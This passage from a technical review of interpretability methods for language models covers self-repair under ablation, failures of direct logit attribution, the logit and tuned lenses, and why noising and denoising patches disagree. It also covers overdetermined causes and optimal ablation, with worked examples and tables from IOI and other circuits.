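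The proposed law covers what a later unit then contributes to the answer:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the upstream signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A relay has a positive γ and contributes less as the signal weakens.

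One of their counterweights, a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B, has own ≈ −0.39 and γ ≈ −0.40. To see what common ablations would do to it, suppose that a single upstream neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and −2 on the matching false one. (These two activations are invented, and Mistral really has two such upstream neurons.) Then m = 1 and Δ = −6. Zero ablation on the true statement gives

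λ = 2(1 − 0) / (−6) = −0.33

E = −0.39 − 0.40 × (−0.33) = −0.26

We can place the other interventions in the same way if we assume that the dataset mean is 1.6 and the prompt drawn for resampling has an activation of 3.

| Intervention on the true statement | Value | Dose λ | Contribution E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | −0.79 |
| Resample ablation | 3 | 0.67 | −0.66 |
| Mean ablation | 1.6 | 0.20 | −0.47 |
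| Midpoint | 1 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Swap with the partner prompt | −2 | −1 | +0.01 |

Under zero ablation, the neuron's opposition shrinks from 0.79 to 0.26. A researcher who saw only these two values might conclude that the model was using the neuron to repair the damage. Mean ablation would show a smaller apparent repair because the dose is different. On the false statement, Δ changes sign, so zero ablation would be a dose of +0.33.

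Zero, mean and resample ablation all apply uncontrolled doses, because the researcher picks the replacement but the data determine where it falls on the axis. When the contrast in a pair is small, a modest difference from the midpoint is a large dose. In the factual data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1. For the IOI task, mean ablation put Name Mover head 9.6 outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Resampling from a balanced set gives doses near +1 or −1, depending on which class the draw comes from.

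Varying doses could explain some of the noise in the earlier results. But Rushing and Nanda worked on ordinary text, where a prompt isn't paired with one that has the opposite answer, so the dose is undefined. Applying this explanation to their data is therefore an extrapolation.

### How well the law fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

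In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They then looked for later units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "wrong". Most of these units were single neurons, and the rest were smaller parts of an attention head's or MLP's output.

They measured a unit's contribution, E, by holding the core at a given dose and replacing the unit's activation with its activation on the partner prompt, where the core received the mirror-image dose. E is the resulting drop in the margin for the correct verdict. It is positive if the unit was supporting that verdict and negative if the unit was opposing it.

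Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the law, but they selected them by testing only the slope, and a unit that switched on gradually would also pass that test.

Better evidence for the straight line comes from doses left out of the fit. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ±½. The predictions explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance. Since the held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, this shows that the response is smooth but not that it is straight, as they acknowledge. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the held-out values with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off, and they claim a linear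 response only between −1 and 1.

The line also doesn't determine whether a unit was already contributing in the intact model. Another Mistral neuron, in layer 24, has own = +0.095 and γ = −0.093. It contributes almost nothing with the core intact (0.095 − 0.093 = 0.002), but +0.095 when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0). By definition it is a counterweight, but Ahmad and colleagues would say that the core's signal had been suppressing it, which is also a fair description of a backup.

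Gong and colleagues constructed a model to prove that a backup can leave no trace, and that model has the same property. If one could remove its main heads gradually, the backup's contribution would rise in a straight line, so its slope would be negative. The law can therefore hold for real backups. It would exclude a component that doesn't respond to small changes in the signal, only to the loss of most of it, and Ahmad and colleagues say they can't rule out such components elsewhere.

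They also claim that the final normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they measured. That figure comes from tests of three strong counterweights, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, at the most extreme dose. At λ = −1, the largest share was 0.6%. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number, yet all three neurons changed sign as the dose increased.

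This doesn't contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, because deletion usually reduces the residual stream's norm, while swapping in the partner prompt's value replaces one signal with another and may not reduce it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their bound doesn't apply to deletion.

The experiments so far cover one task, with the answer read at one position. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only units whose weights point to recognisable truth words. They found 52 counterweights and 16 relays among these units, but counterweights may be rarer or more common among units that are harder to interpret.

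### The dose law on the IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues used the IOI circuit because it supplied components they hadn't chosen themselves. They took Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11, which come late enough to be affected. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. Copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127.

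The law fits the known suppressor very well but does not fit two of the clearest backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6. Neither showed a reliable response to the core, although Wang and colleagues had found that both behave much like Name Movers. These exceptions weaken the law as an explanation of backup heads.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The core left out the third Name Mover, 10.0, which might be the one that matters for 10.6. Also, when Ahmad and colleagues ran the analysis with the choice of reference values they used for the factual task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, though the predictions were less accurate.

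The remaining exception was 11.10, the other Negative Name Mover, which had a curved response. When Ahmad and colleagues added 10.7 to the core, and so controlled it too, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope steepened from −0.070 to −0.270. They count this as a success for the law, since the curve had come from an intermediate head. But it also means that a slope depends on which other components are free to respond, so it can't be a fixed property of the connection between two components.

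### Cutting the direct connection

If a backup head responds directly to the Name Movers' output, removing that output from only the backup head's input should trigger it. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models. In one condition, they ablated the retrieval heads completely. In the other, they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads.

The copy suppressors suppressed less after the cut, as one would expect if they read the retrieval heads' output directly. The backup heads' average contribution to the answer rose after the full ablation, but barely changed or fell slightly after the cut. Losing the direct input wasn't enough to produce the backup response, so other changes in the network must contribute to it.

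This weakens the idea that one mechanism covers both types of head, at least if the mechanism is a direct connection. Ahmad and colleagues found some evidence in the weights for direct connections. Across the ten IOI heads, the slope was larger where the head's query weights were better aligned with what the core writes (rank correlation 0.82). That is hard to reconcile with the path cut, although the two experiments used different models. The path cut does not contradict the dose law, because E includes effects that pass through intermediate components. Ahmad and colleagues leave open which route the compensation takes.

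The cut also causes trouble for an explanation that Rushing and Nanda offer more tentatively. They suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it removes the signal that the job still needs doing. On this view, backups really do take over. In support, they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers had read, and the backups began to copy names. But if the Name Movers cancelled the signal by writing directly to the stream, hiding their output should have set off the backups in Pythia as well. It did not, so for the explanation to hold, the cancellation would have to run through other components.

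The backup responses affect the answer, whatever triggers them. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation in Pythia-12B while holding 34 responding heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.88 instead of 0.58. They used only IOI prompts, so it is unclear whether the contrast between suppressors and backups holds for the compensation Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

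## Reading a component's output as its contribution

Direct logit attribution misleads when a researcher takes a component's attribution as its contribution to the answer, since a later component may have cancelled it. The attributions of all components do add up to the logit difference, apart from the final rescaling, and self-repair can't distort them because the method removes nothing from the model.

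Suppose the model's logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than its logit for "John". An early head A writes a vector that happens to add 2 to this difference. A later head B reads A's output and writes its negative. The other components together add 3.

| | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +2 | −2 | +3 | 3 |
| A removed, B recomputed | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
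| A removed, B frozen | 0 | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| B removed | +2 | 0 | +3 | 5 |

Attribution uses only the first row, where A appears to contribute strongly toward "Mary" and B strongly against it. The second row shows that A makes no difference to the answer. Removing B does change the logit difference, but only because A's output then reaches the unembedding, which never happens in the intact model.

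Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than the residual stream has dimensions, and they speculated that some components free up space by erasing what earlier ones wrote. Head A's vector might be erased because it carries information that only the next layer uses. It would still have a nonzero dot product with the direction that separates "Mary" from "John", as almost any vector does.

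### The erased head in GELU-4L

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a small language model that Nanda trained for interpretability research. It has four layers of eight heads, and its residual stream has 512 dimensions. To measure how much of a component's output b is present in another vector a, they used the projection ratio

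PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

When *a* is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and a ratio of 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

They ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data. For head 0.2, the ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after layer 2's eight attention heads. Six of those heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2. Together they cancelled a median of 90.7% of its output, and at least 113% in a quarter of cases.

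To test whether the six heads would have written the same thing regardless of head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their values, and left the rest of their input unchanged. The heads' writing against head 0.2's output almost disappeared, and 0.91 of that output was still in the stream after layer 2's attention. So the six heads were erasing what they read from head 0.2. The ratio still fell again after layer 2, which suggests that later components also erase head 0.2's output.

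The researchers then applied attribution to the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 samples. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on head 0.2. The contributions of head 0.2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads removed 0.61 logits for every logit credited to head 0.2. This 61% can differ from the 90.7% because it covers only the direction between two tokens, while the 90.7% covers the whole vector.

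The researchers also wrote four prompts designed to make attribution fail. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Attribution assigns head 0.2 a contribution in favour of "bottom". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, its attributed contribution hardly changed. The same swap greatly changed the attributed contributions of the other high-scoring heads they tested.

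Janiak and colleagues conclude from this that head 0.2 does not directly contribute to these four predictions. The swap alone doesn't establish that, since a head could favour "bottom" on every text and still have a real effect. The conclusion also depends on the evidence that later heads erase the output. Janiak and colleagues chose tokens that match the head's usual output, so the four prompts don't show how often attribution fails in practice. They studied one head in one small model and call for work on others.

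### How much of the logit cancels

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured cancellation in 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Six were trained for the study, and twelve were released by other groups. The components were single MLP neurons and single attention channels (a head in GPT-2 small has 64). Contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution across the models, and to twenty times in the main model, which has GPT-2 small's architecture.

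For a net contribution of 1 logit, a ratio of seven means about 8 logits in favour and 7 against. Oskin's abstract instead describes the opposing total as seven times "the mass carrying" the token. That phrase must mean the net contribution, because if it meant the total support, the opposition would exceed the support and the net would be negative.

Because positive and negative contributions cancel, a circuit's apparent size depends on how they are totaled. In the main model, the 53 components with the largest contributions add up to 90% of the net total. When components are ranked by absolute value, reaching 90% of the absolute total takes 23,971 of them, about half the model.

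The smaller count needs support from an intervention, since those 53 components provide only a few per cent of all the positive contributions. Oskin therefore removed the highest-ranked components. Removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. But removing the top 4, 16 or 64 lowered the token's logit by only 42% to 50% of what attribution predicted. Oskin attributes this shortfall to self-repair, though erasure would also produce one.

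These results don't show that the erasure in GELU-4L is common, because tens of thousands of small contributions with mixed signs will largely cancel even if no component responds to any other. Oskin attributes most of the cancelling contributions to the model moving information between layers and keeping the stream organised. This explanation is supported by the finding that, in the main model, a fixed linear map of the stream entering a layer accounted for 74% of what the layer added. Erasure could be part of this process, but the experiment didn't measure it separately.

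### Early readouts and the tuned lens

Nanda's list of open problems suggested looking for failures of attribution in GPT-Neo Small, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, because of a related technique called the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the lens in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. It applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the later layers. Apart from rescaling, this gives the sum of the direct attributions of everything written to the stream so far. If later layers have to transform the stream before the unembedding can decode it, both techniques give misleading results for the early components.

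In GPT-2, the lens's predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer. In GPT-Neo Small, it predicts very unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. Commenters on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* discuss fixing this by running the intermediate stream through the final layer before unembedding it. One suggests that this layer is effectively part of the unembedding.

The same commenter found that GPT-Neo's token embeddings share a large constant vector. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has a length of 11. This explains why the lens returns the same token for every raw embedding, whereas in GPT-2 it nearly always returns the input token. The shared vector may not explain the failure in the middle layers.

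*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that keeping the last layer only partly fixes the logit lens in the larger GPT-Neo models. It also reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer ℓ:

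TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ. The vector b_ℓ approximates what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's representation into the one the final layer uses. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

The logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The tuned lens greatly reduces this bias. It also predicts the next token much better than the logit lens across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters.

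A trained probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and erased them from the model's residual stream. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, interventions had less similar effects on the lens and the model at early layers than at later ones.

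The tuned lens predicts the model's final output from the whole residual stream and does not measure how much each component contributed. A researcher could pass a single head's output through A_ℓ, the lens's learned matrix for layer ℓ. If later heads always erased that output, training should have led the matrix to shrink it. But the matrix is the same for every prompt, so it can't show whether later heads erased the output on a particular prompt, or which heads did so.

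### Lowering wrong answers and changing the scale

Nanda also noted that a component can matter without adding to the right answer's logit, for example by lowering the logits of wrong answers. If "Mary", "John" and "Susan" each have a probability of one third, a head that lowers the logit of "Susan" by 5 raises the probability of "Mary" to about 50%. The head's attribution to "Mary" is zero, and so is its attribution to the difference between "Mary" and "John". The logit difference reveals suppression only of the wrong answer the researcher chose for the comparison.

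Attribution can find such heads if one examines the other logits. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this for a model that places digits in a grid. One head specialises in columns 4 to 6. If one of those columns already contains a digit, the head lowers that digit's logit throughout the column.

Oskin looked for components in language models that suppress one particular competing token and found none. In six models, the losing token usually still had positive net support, and the contributions against it were no larger than those against any other token. Since Oskin examined single neurons and channels on general text, this result doesn't rule out whole attention heads that suppress a token in particular contexts, as copy-suppression heads do.

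A component can also affect the logits by changing the normalisation. If its output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and to every token's unembedding direction, its attribution is zero for every token. But if that output is three quarters as long as the rest of the stream, it makes the stream 1.25 times as long. The final layer norm then shrinks a logit difference of 3.5 to 2.8, which halves the odds in favour of "Mary".

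Some current work, such as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), leaves the normalisation out of the sum. Oskin divides by the scale measured on the intact run, which makes the contributions add up correctly but still doesn't credit any component for changing the scale. Nanda recommended checking how the scale varies across texts, because it sometimes clusters around two values.

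### Telling erasure from backup

Attribution is most reliable for late components that write the answer directly, because few later components can erase or transform their output. In GPT-2 small, it correctly identified the Name Movers, which looked unimportant when heads were ablated one at a time. Attribution can still overstate the importance of late components. In Oskin's main model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct attribution as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half. Some of the released models did not show this pattern.

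This bias also affects what researchers have learned about self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers because they relied on attribution, which is less reliable farther from the unembedding. Attribution can also credit too many components. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that fit formulas to data, found that attribution produced larger circuits than patching did, with no clear cut-off.

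Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging attribution over prompts with different correct answers. A head that always favours "bottom" gets positive attribution when "bottom" is correct and negative attribution when "top" is correct, so its average falls towards zero. Averaging therefore exposes a constant output like head 0.2's, but it doesn't expose an output that varies with the answer and is then erased.

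They also recommend activation patching, which lets later components respond to the change. If a head has a large attribution but patching or removing it changes little, other components may have made up for the loss, as they did for the Name Movers, or later heads may have been erasing the head's output all along. In the second case, attribution overstates the head's role.

The projection ratio on the intact run can help to distinguish backup from erasure. If a backup takes over only after the original head is removed, that head's output should still be present at the end of the intact run, whereas an erased output will already be gone. Subtracting the output from the later heads' value inputs, as in GELU-4L, then identifies which heads erase it. Both checks can miss a copy-suppression head, because it may cancel only the part of the output that favours the answer, and it finds its target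 through its queries. To detect one, the researcher also has to track the answer's logit and subtract the output from the later heads' query inputs.

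## Patching in two directions gives two answers

Activation patching is a common check on attribution, but its result depends on the direction of the patch. For the same component and pair of prompts, noising can show an effect of 0 while denoising shows an effect of 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two toy circuits in which components A and B determine an output Y. In the OR circuit, Y is 1 if at least one component is 1, while in the AND circuit, Y is 1 only if both are. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

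In the OR circuit, noising A sets it to 0, but B is still 1, so Y stays at 1 and the effect is 0. Denoising A sets it to 1 in a run where B is 0. This raises Y from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1.

The AND circuit gives the opposite results. Noising A lowers Y from 1 to 0, while denoising A changes nothing because B is still 0. B gives the same results as A in both circuits. A researcher who only noised components one at a time would therefore miss both A and B in the OR circuit, and one who only denoised them one at a time would miss both in the AND circuit.

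In a transformer, an AND often arises because a later component depends on an earlier one's output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, noising either the head or the neuron destroys the answer. Denoising the head doesn't restore it, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron does, because the model computed the neuron's saved activation from both clean words. So denoising one late component can restore the behaviour without revealing the earlier components it relies on.

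### The interaction effect

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact difference between the two measurements. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the patched component. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outputs of ordinary runs. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt with M set to its corrupted value, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the output on the corrupted prompt with M set to its clean value. Then

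noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

pure effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The pure effect is what denoising measures. Subtracting it from the noising effect leaves

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

and therefore

noising effect = pure effect + interaction

We can check this in the table, which gives the results of patching A in the toy circuits and in a third circuit where Y = A + B.

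| Circuit | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | Noising effect | Pure effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is how much A's effect changes when B is clean instead of corrupted. A clean B makes A redundant in the OR circuit and useful in the AND circuit.

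"Pure" is a term from causal inference and doesn't mean this number is the component's true importance. In the AND circuit, the pure effect of A is 0, though the circuit can't work without A.

### Why every component has a bypass

A component only adds its output to the residual stream, so everything already there continues past it to later layers. For an attention head, the outputs of the other heads in its layer go around it too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call all of this the component's bypass, and it corresponds to B in the toy circuits. Patching a head doesn't change its bypass, which is clean when noising and corrupted when denoising.

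Later layers receive the sum of the head's output and the bypass. Attention, MLP layers and layer norm are all nonlinear, so the effect of changing the head's output can depend on what the bypass contains. If later layers responded linearly to the sum, the effect would be the same whatever the bypass contained, and the interaction would be zero.

Let δ_M be the difference between the head's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the same difference for the bypass. Let Ψ be the function that the rest of the model computes from the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

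interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how sharply the response of the later layers curves.

A one-dimensional case shows how this works. Suppose the stream is a single number z, and Ψ(z) = z². Then

interaction = (z + δ_M + δ_B)² − (z + δ_M)² − (z + δ_B)² + z² = 2 δ_M δ_B

Halving both differences cuts the interaction to a quarter. In a real model the curvature varies, so the proof shows only that the interaction is at most the product of the two distances and the greatest curvature in the region. The interaction can be large when the prompts produce very different activations, but it doesn't have to be. In models compiled from hand-written programs, for instance, it is mostly zero.

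Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the patched activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the activations had moved.

### How far the two rankings disagree

They then ranked every attention head by its noising effect and by its pure effect, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

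| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | Last two digits of the year changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
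| Greater-than | Last two digits of the year changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. The two IOI results for GPT-2 small support this, since they differ only in the corrupted prompt. But the number of changed words is a poor measure of similarity. The greater-than prompts differ only in two digits, yet the rankings disagree about as much as they do for IOI with three unrelated names. The proof uses distances between activations, and a small change to the text can change the activations a lot.

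The correlation also covers every head in the model, including many with almost no effect, whose order matters little. One has to look at the important heads individually to see whether the rankings disagree about them.

### The heads that each ranking misses

The table gives the results for some of the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names. The numbers in brackets are ranks among all 144 heads.

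| Head | Class | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
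| 4.11 | Previous Token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

The top five heads in one ranking have no head in common with the top five in the other.

Noising, which corrupts a head in the clean run, undervalues the heads that write the answer. Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Noising the same head lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because later components offset most of the loss. Noising even makes head 9.6, which also writes the answer, appear harmful.

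The same negative interaction hides backup heads. Four of the eight documented backups behave like Name Movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising effect. A list of the top 26 heads by noising effect would still include three of them, with effects of less than 0.2, but would miss head 9.0.

Ranking by pure effect misses most of the heads that detect a repeated name, which is a step towards the answer. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads are in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one, 5.5, is in the top 26 by pure effect. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads does not give the others the input they need.

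S-Inhibition head 8.6 has a similar problem. It steers the Name Movers away from "John" and so towards "Mary", but they can't copy "Mary" because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues associate a negative interaction with backup compensation, but their own tests show that the two are only loosely linked. When they ablated the three Name Movers, the noising effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 changed by no more than 0.02, although all three heads have negative interactions. Head 11.2 has almost no interaction, yet it went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A head's interaction describes its dependence on the rest of the model as a whole, so finding the Name Movers' backups still requires ablating the Name Movers.

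A positive sign is ambiguous too. It can mean that a head helps only when other components are also clean, as with Induction head 5.5, or that a head does less harm when those components are clean, as with Negative Name Mover 10.7.

### Removing more heads can do less damage

When researchers patch several heads at once, the heads interact with each other, as the Name Movers and their backups do. Researchers therefore can't predict a whole circuit's behavior from measurements of single heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an example of this.

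Replacing all 144 heads' outputs with their values on the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. Replacing only those 26 lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

Replacing every head gives exactly the output of the corrupted prompt, because information about the names can reach the last position only through attention heads, and the last word is the same in both prompts. On average, that output favours neither "Mary" nor "John". Ablating only the circuit leaves the other 118 heads processing the clean prompt, and without the circuit they push the model towards "John".

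Ablating those 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so whether the heads help or harm depends on the state of the circuit. Ablating a circuit can also do more damage than ablating the whole model. If the damage from ablating the whole model counts as 100%, the IOI circuit accounts for 129% of the behaviour.

### Overdetermined causes

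The OR circuit is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks shatter it together. On the counterfactual theory of causation, a simple test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by this test neither throw was a cause. Ablating or noising a single component applies the same test.

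In a network, two neurons could each be enough to push a third close to its maximum activation. Removing only one of them barely changes the third, so a search that tests each neuron separately would discard both.

Mueller compares backup heads to preemption, a different case in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's never hits the bottle. Preemption is easier to investigate because a researcher who has found the first cause can remove it and see what takes over. When causes are simultaneous, the researcher may not find one to remove in the first place.

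It is unclear how common simultaneous overdetermination is in language models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large one, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since found a partial case in GPT-2 small, on the greater-than task. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowered their performance measure by 0.374, ablating MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate drops. Noising one layer at a time would find both layers but underestimate their combined effect.

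Mueller recommends testing each component both by ablating it when it is active and by injecting a high activation when it is not. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify edges by searching for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to what they call an ADDER gate, where contributions add. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same rule.

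The accuracy of the classification depends on how comparable the two searches are. If one has a stricter cut-off, it will drop some edges whose effects simply add, and the rule will mislabel them as AND or OR.

Noising and denoising single components can also both miss a circuit. Suppose that Y is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if C and D are both 1. Noising A has no effect because C and D still suffice. Denoising A has no effect because B is still 0. The interaction is also 0, and the same results hold for B, C and D. Only patching groups of components would reveal this circuit, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of components.

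### The value that replaces an activation

Ablation doesn't require a second prompt, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement value, and that value can itself do damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects the component's importance.

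Zero ablation is especially prone to spoofing because it removes any constant output that later layers rely on, while mean ablation preserves it. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses mean ablation for this reason, following Nanda. Mean-ablating the first-layer heads of a model trained on number sequences raised its mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so their outputs hardly depended on the input.

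Zero-ablating the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small breaks almost everything the model does, but the replacement value is only part of the explanation. McDougall and colleagues found that later layers rely on this layer's output to identify the token at each position. When they subtracted the original token embedding from the residual stream just after this layer, the model's average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The layer in effect completes the embedding, so ablating it removes the token information that later layers use.

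Mean ablation doesn't avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues used it in the knockout that reversed the sign of the IOI logit difference. Knocking out the other eleven MLP layers together had a similar effect, leaving a logit difference of −1.1.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(M with the component set to a, M)

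Here M is the model, and L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. Gradient descent, starting from the component's mean, finds a*.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, a*. Zero and the mean are constants, and the average damage from resampling is an average over the damage from many constants. Since a* also carries no information about the individual prompt, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing.

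They compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. The middle column shows, for the median component, the damage from optimal ablation as a share of each method's damage. The last column compares each method's ranking of components to the ranking from noising with unrelated names.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with noising |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
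| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled from another IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for almost nine tenths of the damage that zero ablation does to a typical component. The share in the middle column would be 88.9% for noising with unrelated names. A well-matched corrupted prompt therefore comes close to the optimal constant without any training, though such a prompt may be hard to construct for some behaviours.

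Li and Janson also used their method, optimal ablation, to evaluate the published IOI circuit. An automated search using optimal ablation found a circuit of the same size that did 29% less damage than the published one. Using the other ablation methods, the search found smaller circuits that did 84% to 85% less damage. Li and Janson argue that a circuit worked out so carefully should be close to the best for its size, and that spoofing makes it look poor under the other methods. Their argument depends on the published circuit being nearly right, but the circuit's failures on the completeness test are a reason to doubt that.

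Optimal ablation can't detect a function that is the same on every prompt in the dataset. If a head always signals that a name should come next, the best constant will preserve that signal and the head will seem unimportant. Optimal ablation doesn't solve redundancy either. In the OR circuit, replacing A with any value does no damage.

### Choosing the prompts and the direction

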